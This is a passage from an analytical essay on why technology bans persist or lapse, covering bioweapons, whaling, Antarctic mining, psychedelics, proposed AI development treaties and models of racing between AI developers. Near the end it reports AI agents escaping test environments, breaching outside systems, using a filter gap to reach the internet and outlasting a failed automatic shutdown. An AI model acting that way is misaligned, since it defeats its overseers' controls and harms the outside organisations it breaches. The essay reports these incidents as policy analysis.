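The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. At about the same time, it greatly enlarged its own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, worked with the military to turn plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

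Soviet weapons scientists worked on strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Giving bacteria new resistance genes was one of the two types of experiment that Berg's committee had asked scientists worldwide to postpone. The open scientific community paused that work, considered the risks and resumed it under rules, while the Soviet laboratories applied it to weapons without any such discussion.

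In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not grasp the size of the biological weapons programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

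Helfer criticises scholars who equate leaving a treaty with breaking it. A state that withdraws gives notice, sometimes explains itself, and exposes its conduct to scrutiny, while a state that cheats keeps benefiting from the other members' restraint. For the Soviet leadership, open withdrawal would have been worse than cheating because it would have invited rivals to resume their own work.

Violating a ban in secret is a kind of exit, because the forbidden work still gets done, but it has few of the benefits of an open exit. Readers across Europe could judge Galileo's book once printers in Leiden published it, but nobody outside Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, could check its results, copy anything useful or learn from its accidents. Secrecy also favours weapons over most civilian products, which are worth little unless they can be sold. A ban that people can evade only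 in secret may therefore stop a technology's useful applications more thoroughly than its harmful ones.

The convention has no inspection system, which is unusual. Koremenos found that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organisation in monitoring. The lack of inspections may also partly explain why no member has ever withdrawn, since a government can hide a weapons laboratory without leaving the convention. Japan had to give notice of withdrawal because, although it could disguise the size of the *Yamato*, it could not build a larger fleet unnoticed. A treaty's long life is therefore poor evidence that its members obey it, particularly when nobody can verify their conduct. In its 2025 compliance report, the American State Department again accused Russia and North Korea of violating the convention.

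### Who must agree to reopen

The whaling moratorium shows how much the duration of a ban can depend on the voting rule. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, because several whale species were close to extinction and estimates of the others were unreliable. The commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to assess the effects and consider other limits by 1990. Changing the limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

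As promised, the commission's scientists designed a cautious formula for setting catches that would not endanger a population, and the commission accepted it in principle in 1994. But the members never agreed on inspections and enforcement, so nobody has used the formula to set a commercial catch limit. In 2006 the members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

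Under a three-quarters rule, the default holds whenever support for a restriction lies between a quarter and three-quarters of the votes. If 60 per cent of members favour a permanent ban, it stays, because repeal needs three-quarters. If 60 per cent favour the same ban with a sunset clause, it lapses, because renewal needs three-quarters. The people who draft the default therefore determine the outcome for that range of opinion, perhaps decades in advance.

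Sunset clauses do not fully protect against ossification, because members can renew a rule indefinitely. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years to decide its future, and in 1995 the members made it permanent. A sunset clause can also end a restriction while there are still good reasons for it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 after its one permitted extension, although the weapons were no less dangerous than before.

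A government can use a withdrawal clause without winning a majority. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and let each government judge whether they had. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended six months later. For nearly thirty years it had banned the testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

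Whaling countries also escaped the moratorium one by one. Norway had objected in time, so the moratorium never bound it. Iceland withdrew from the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that freed it from the moratorium. In 2018 Japan lost a vote to reopen commercial whaling by 41 to 27, and it left the commission the next year. These exits relieved the pressure for repeal, as Hirschman would have expected, because the countries that cared most no longer needed to persuade anyone.

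Antarctica has the strictest terms in the table. Its mining ban has no expiry date, although newspapers often write that it expires in 2048. Until 2048, the main members of the Antarctic Treaty can change the ban only unanimously. After that, any one of them can demand a review conference. Lifting the ban would require a legally binding system for regulating mining, and all 26 states that were full members in 1991 would have to ratify the change. If members adopted a change that did not take effect within three years, any member could withdraw with two years' notice. A country that wanted to mine would therefore have to wait until about 2053 at the earliest.

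### Demand, and the interests a ban creates

The bans that formally stayed in force longest required their members to give up little at first. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because the country had nuclear weapons. Vegetable oils and petroleum had already replaced whale oil in most of its uses when commercial whaling was banned. Mining under Antarctic ice would be ruinously expensive, and the same minerals are available elsewhere. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research lasted for decades while no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. We can learn very little from such bans about what would happen if the technology became valuable.

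Recombinant DNA was the opposite case, with thousands of scientists and soon many investors waiting to use it. Psychedelics had patients who might benefit, but no company could expect to profit from a drug whose patent had expired. Charitable donors partly funded the revival, and companies joined later, once they could patent particular forms of psilocybin.

A ban also changes who will argue about it. Environmental groups raised money and gained members by campaigning against whaling, and whale-watching companies now earn a living from live whales. Drug-control agencies acquired staff and budgets. Meanwhile, a ban's opponents may disappear, and after twenty years few people may be left who know what it prevents. Psychiatrists who had given LSD in the 1960s retired without training successors, and a student choosing a career in 1980 had good reason to study something else.

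These interests don't always favour the restriction. The naval treaty turned a faction of Japanese officers into committed opponents of arms control. Their ships already existed, they knew exactly what the treaty denied them, and they had a government they could capture. Would-be scientists in a field that doesn't exist yet would be much weaker opponents.

### Ossification or a good reason

A ban can last because the reasons for it still hold, not just because it has become hard to change. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted mainly because most governments still agree with it. The case against germ weapons is at least as strong now as in 1972, because genetic engineering has made more dangerous organisms possible. Protecting Antarctica's environment also remains a good reason to prohibit mining there, though no government has yet had a strong economic motive to challenge that ban.

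The whaling ban is harder to judge. By the early 1990s the original argument for it, that nobody could set safe catches, no longer applied to the more plentiful minke whales. Philip Hammond, the chairman of the commission's scientific committee, resigned in 1993 in protest that the commission's members were ignoring the committee's advice. But many people had come to believe that killing whales is cruel, whatever their numbers. People who share that belief will say the ban now has a better justification, while others will say it has outlasted its purpose as a conservation measure, and evidence about whale numbers cannot settle that disagreement.

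Psychedelics fit the definition of ossification better. The convention reserves Schedule I for drugs that are especially dangerous and have little or no medical use. Showing a medical use required research, which the listing made slow and expensive. The resulting lack of evidence then seemed to justify keeping the drugs in Schedule I. Strict control of sales might have been right all along, because recreational use was risky and still is, but the burden on supervised research outlasted the reasons for it.

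The 2010 geoengineering decision could become circular in the same way. Members of the biodiversity convention agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small studies in controlled settings, which is more than the drug convention did to encourage research. The decision is also not binding, and the United States is not a member of the convention. In 2012 a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Canada, hoping to feed plankton and salmon, and since 2022 an American start-up has released sulphur dioxide from balloons.

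The evidence that would justify large-scale use does not yet exist, so the original reason for the restriction still holds. But some of that evidence concerns how particles behave in the open stratosphere, which no controlled setting fully reproduces. If governments refuse to permit any outdoor experiment large enough to measure this, they could still lack an adequate scientific basis in 2060.

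## Proposed international limits on AI development

The most detailed plan for halting advanced AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It presents a draft treaty with no end date, in fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control such a system before building one, and that losing control of it could kill everyone.

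They therefore want to stop progress towards it everywhere, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to remove the kind of exit option that protected Galileo's books. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies and that this one would give up real benefits.

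### How the limits would work

The treaty measures a training run, the computation that creates or improves a model, by the number of arithmetic steps it takes. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> steps, or add more than 10<sup>23</sup> to an existing one. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some developers had already exceeded the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> steps.

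Inspectors could enforce this compute limit by monitoring chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Within 120 days, members would have to house every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in declared buildings open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s could reach 10<sup>22</sup> steps in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

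A limit on computation would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> steps to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years from now, and nobody would need permission to train it. The treaty would therefore also restrict work on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

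At first, the United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the thresholds alone, but only for thirty days.

### Who could still leave

The treaty would permit a good deal of AI work. Companies could keep running their existing models. Research on medical diagnosis, new materials or robots for particular tasks would be unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The technical body could also allow runs above the ceiling for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

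A training run between the two thresholds, however, would need written approval from both an American inspector and a Chinese one. Because both must approve, this is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. If each inspector independently approved 90 per cent of worthwhile projects, 81 per cent of those projects would go ahead. A company refused in one member country would face inspectors from the same two governments in every other member country.

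A country could decline to sign, but it would gain little freedom. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, so it could end up with less AI than members have. It might rent computing power from data centres in member countries, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, any member could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft requires such attacks to be necessary and proportionate and to stop once the threat is gone.

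Foreign rulers once sheltered people whose work was forbidden at home. Under the draft treaty, members would instead offer asylum to people who reported forbidden research, and could not host anyone doing it.

A member could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the condition used in the ABM Treaty. During those 12 months it would have to destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or hand them over to the council's control. After leaving, it would face the same threat of force as any other outsider. Withdrawal would free a state from the treaty's obligations without giving it access to the forbidden technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find.

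These rules would probably bind small states much more reliably than the two states in charge. Nobody could safely bomb a data centre in a country with a large nuclear arsenal. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both council members, and the draft does not require either to recuse itself when the suspected site is on its own territory. Each would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

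Some exit would still be possible in secret. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. But as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, outsiders could neither check such work nor learn from its accidents.

### What would end the treaty

None of the fifteen articles contains a test for ending the halt. In their discussion of the plan, Scher and colleagues say that the conditions "may include" a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also mention an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision. Governments might want to add solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Each addition could be sensible but would also be another reason to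 keep the halt in place.

The council members would have to agree to lift the restrictions. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, which the council could ignore. If the United States and China both wanted to lift the restrictions, doing so would be much easier than ending the whaling moratorium, which requires a three-quarters majority, but the rest of the world could not overrule an objection from either country.

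Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that it can respond quickly. Suppose each member independently has a 70 per cent chance of favouring ending the halt. The chance that all members favour it would be 49 per cent on a council of two and 17 per cent on a council of five. A larger, more representative council would therefore find it harder to let AI development resume.

Some proponents of an international halt think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prefer to prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early. That is reasonable if ending it early is easy. But the conditions they suggest for ending it could become circular, as the rules on psychedelics did. Governments would want evidence that alignment methods work on very capable systems, but the treaty would stop developers from building the systems needed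 to test those methods.

The draft offers two partial ways out. Researchers could keep studying the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above the ceiling by mid-2025, and the technical body could permit larger runs for safety evaluations. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability. If they are right, success with the older models might not convince a cautious government.

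### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke's 2026 paper starts from this gap and assumes a milder agreement that limits computing power but not research, so AI would keep improving. The NATO countries and China would sign, while a few outside states would still have some ability to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems). Members could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

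None of the eight treaties in his survey, which cover subjects from nuclear missiles to the climate, includes a test for whether it has succeeded. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke looks for conditions under which members would raise the compute limit, probably in several steps. He judges each type of condition by its accuracy, its verifiability, how much sovereignty it leaves states, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. An accurate condition is met when, and only when, the danger has been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether members have met it. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war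 in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
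| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgments, and they are not entirely consistent with his text, where he rates the precedent for having no condition as low. His reasons are more useful than the grades. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause AI incidents on purpose, and a good safety record with today's AI would be weak evidence that stronger systems are safe. If the condition were a global project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

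Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to define how much is enough. A council of experts could decide, although governments might disagree with its view of the risks. A technical test would be more definite but could mislead. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty based on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

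Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for relaxing the limit until later. The limit would take effect immediately and run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He takes the idea from the 1985 ozone convention, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. He reverses the order for AI because the technology changes too fast for governments to wait for research before imposing limits.

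This plan protects better against ossification than a treaty of unlimited duration, because the first stage lapses unless governments agree to continue. The protection weakens once they accept a set of conditions, because Finke proposes no time limit for the second stage. Conditions that looked achievable in the fifth year could keep the limit in place for decades if they proved unachievable. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date also has a drawback, since developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as it did.

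Members could withdraw from the treaty after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke imagines an outside state that suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. The notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

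If no outside state could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave an agreement that has no such clause unless all the other members consent, though there are exceptions for implied withdrawal rights and unforeseen fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke reasons that members need the clause mainly to respond to an outside rival. But without a capable outsider, the blocked work could legally continue only in a member state that leaves, so his plan would remove the legal exit when no other exit was left.

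If the danger is real, there is a good argument for barring members from withdrawing. The unilateralist's curse implies that the member most likely to withdraw is the one that most underestimates the risk. Finke also points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no member could leave before the end of 1936. That example supports barring withdrawal for a fixed period, such as the first five years of Finke's proposal, but not for a second stage of unknown length.

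### The cost of waiting for people now alive

In its plan, the institute treats delay mainly as protection. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

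He takes the average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it immediately would kill everyone. Launching it then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

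This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. It also depends on treating 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. But as Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for a moderate dislike of such gambles, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

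A more realistic choice is when to launch, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one (1 in 1,400). In Bostrom's basic model, life expectancy is highest after a wait of

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

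If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It produces these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly, but if it hardly falls, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths unless the risk is very high to begin with.

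These short waits can still leave considerable danger. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after nine years, when there is still a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Many people would find that monstrous, partly because they care about the generations who would then never be born. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations out, so his 97 per cent figure is based only on the interests of people alive now. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if future people count too and the delay makes extinction less likely.

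Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready for use, because they can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system widely.

Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained such a system. Once it exists, they argue, governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. The disagreement depends largely on what researchers can learn safely from a finished system. An early halt would delay the most useful research if they can learn to control the system only by studying it, but Bostrom's pause would come too late if the system could escape control during the tests.

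### Whether a pause would become permanent

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Work could move to secret programmes or less cooperative states. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends. He also warns that a pause presented as brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

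Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Decision-makers could likewise postpone AI every time the agreed date arrived. Even perfectly consistent decision-makers could do this, because they are seldom very old or very ill and a wait of a few decades may suit them. Their successors may then have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent such endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

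The danger therefore depends on the kind of pause. A company that uses its lead to take extra precautions will probably stop waiting when a rival catches up. A national ban can last longer, and if it exempts the armed forces, it may push AI towards military uses. Bostrom thinks an international ban is more likely to become permanent, because under tight enforcement "there would be no place where AI development could continue". Looser enforcement would preserve an exit, but mainly for uncooperative states and covert projects.

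Critics reply that much of this list describes pauses that fail. They argue that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so AI would not suddenly leap ahead when the pause ended. They add that international controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons have not produced a world tyranny, and that large data centres are at present no harder to control than those materials and weapons. On permanence, they say a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was acceptable.

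The reply about failed pauses is fair, but governments cannot know in advance which kind of pause they will get. The comparison with nuclear material works better for a limit on chips than for a ban on research, which would require officials to watch what people study and publish. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such powers, but consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

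A pause that can end only by consensus could still become permanent, because the participant who is hardest to satisfy decides when it ends. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. The whaling moratorium, for example, did not end when scientists agreed on safe catches. More people want AI than want whaling, however. Companies and investors would press hard to resume work, as geneticists did in 1974, and this would help prevent an indefinite pause in its first years. After thirty years, many of those companies would be gone, and the pressure might be much weaker.

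### Calls and agreements in late 2026

Governments and companies began to discuss the pace of AI much more seriously in September 2026, but they have agreed to very little. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

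Later that month, OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models, after one of its AI agents had evaded a restriction on internet access. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI will decide for itself when it has met that condition, and its pause does not restrain any other company.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their treaty that begins with joint declarations and shared information, continues with secure channels between officials, and reaches verified limits only in its third stage. The new dialogue resembles the early steps on that route, but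 it commits neither country to the later ones.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

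None of these steps legally requires any country or company to limit AI development. If one developer stops, another can continue, in the same country or abroad.

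## What competition between states costs

When states are independent, an inventor banned in one can continue in another, but rival states can also push one another into risks that each would rather avoid. In past centuries, rivalry mostly led to wars that killed millions of people but left enough survivors to rebuild. If future weapons or AI systems could kill nearly everyone, competition between states might be more dangerous than the stagnation that a unified world risks.

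### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for a problem that states face when no higher authority protects them. A state arms to feel safe. Even if nobody wants a war, its neighbours can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they may arm too, and all of them end up poorer and no safer.

Suppose two states each value the outcome at 4 if neither arms, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm, and 0 if only the other arms. Both like mutual restraint best. But if a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its neighbour will hold back will therefore arm, and the neighbour will then trust it less.

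Suspicious governments are sometimes right, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With nuclear missiles, it is often hard to tell. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the example of hardened silos, which help a country's missiles survive an attack so that it can strike back, but enough of those missiles could also destroy the other side's forces in a first strike.

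Submarines eased this problem because an attacker was very unlikely to find them all. Until the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had forces that were reasonably secure from attack, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The arms race continued anyway, and the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986.

### A model of racing

A race to invent something is also risky, because competitors can save time by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk with *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

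Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, and when it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 know nothing about their own or each other's capability and choose the same *s*, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains ε*s*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, an average loss of ε/2. A team therefore benefits from cutting as long as *s* is above one half. Both teams cut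 to one half, so neither gains an advantage over the other, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

With any number of teams, the same reasoning gives

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by dropping precautions, but this stops being worthwhile once the risk is large enough. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, so a narrow lead allows few precautions. The table gives the risk of disaster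 in each case when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. But extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

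Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. In practice, they put more weight on building trust, sharing discoveries and persuading teams to merge.

### What the racing model leaves out

In the model, a single team has no one to race, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. This result favors a world government only because the model assumes that a team without rivals is careful and knows which precautions work. A real monopoly might be complacent, and it would have no competitors whose accidents it could learn from.

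The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. Some do, but a laboratory that can't control its own systems may lose weeks to accidents, and customers will pay for products that behave reliably. The second team to finish may also still be able to sell a useful product, which would give it less reason to gamble than if it got nothing. And a team would have to be extremely hostile to a rival to consider the rival's success as bad as a disaster that might kill its own members too.

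Other simplifications may make the race look safer than it is. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also assume that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real teams may underestimate the risk, and the unilateralist's curse implies that the most optimistic team is the most likely to go ahead.

The result about information concerns what teams know about capabilities, not dangers. Teams that shared evidence of how an AI system might escape control could all become more careful. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. The inspections in the proposed AI treaties would reveal much about capabilities, but they would also limit what anyone could gain by skimping on safety.

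I would therefore not use the percentages as forecasts. The model does show that sensible competitors can accept a large risk of disaster that none of them wants.

### A near-miss in 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the crew seem never to have received it. They were exhausted, the air was foul, and they had a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and told his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and helped calm him. Other veterans of the flotilla have doubted parts of Orlov's story.

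Nobody knows how likely the captain was to fire, or whether a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to general war. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who attended the same meetings, thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as one in a hundred, which is less than a thirtieth of Kennedy's lower figure.

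The longer record doesn't settle the annual risk of nuclear war either. The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A run that long would occur about 46 per cent of the time if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and about 93 per cent of the time if it were 0.1 per cent. The record is therefore quite compatible with either figure, but over another two centuries the probability of a nuclear war would be 87 per cent at the higher risk and 18 per cent at the lower. The record may also make the risk look lower than it was, since a war that killed most people would have left far fewer to make this calculation.

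### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

AI companies provide more recent evidence of how competitors treat precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the last column of the table, where the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be.

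Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also paused because of early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

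OpenAI's pause in September was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a model in training used a gap in a filter to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

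OpenAI then cut its models off from the live internet during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave limited access. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow model releases, and it still described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

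These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always eliminates precautions, since neither company waited for its rivals to agree. But the pauses were short, they followed embarrassing incidents that the companies had good commercial reasons not to repeat, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic's old pledge covered a harder case, a halt of unknown length while a competitor caught up, and nobody has yet shown that a company would accept that.

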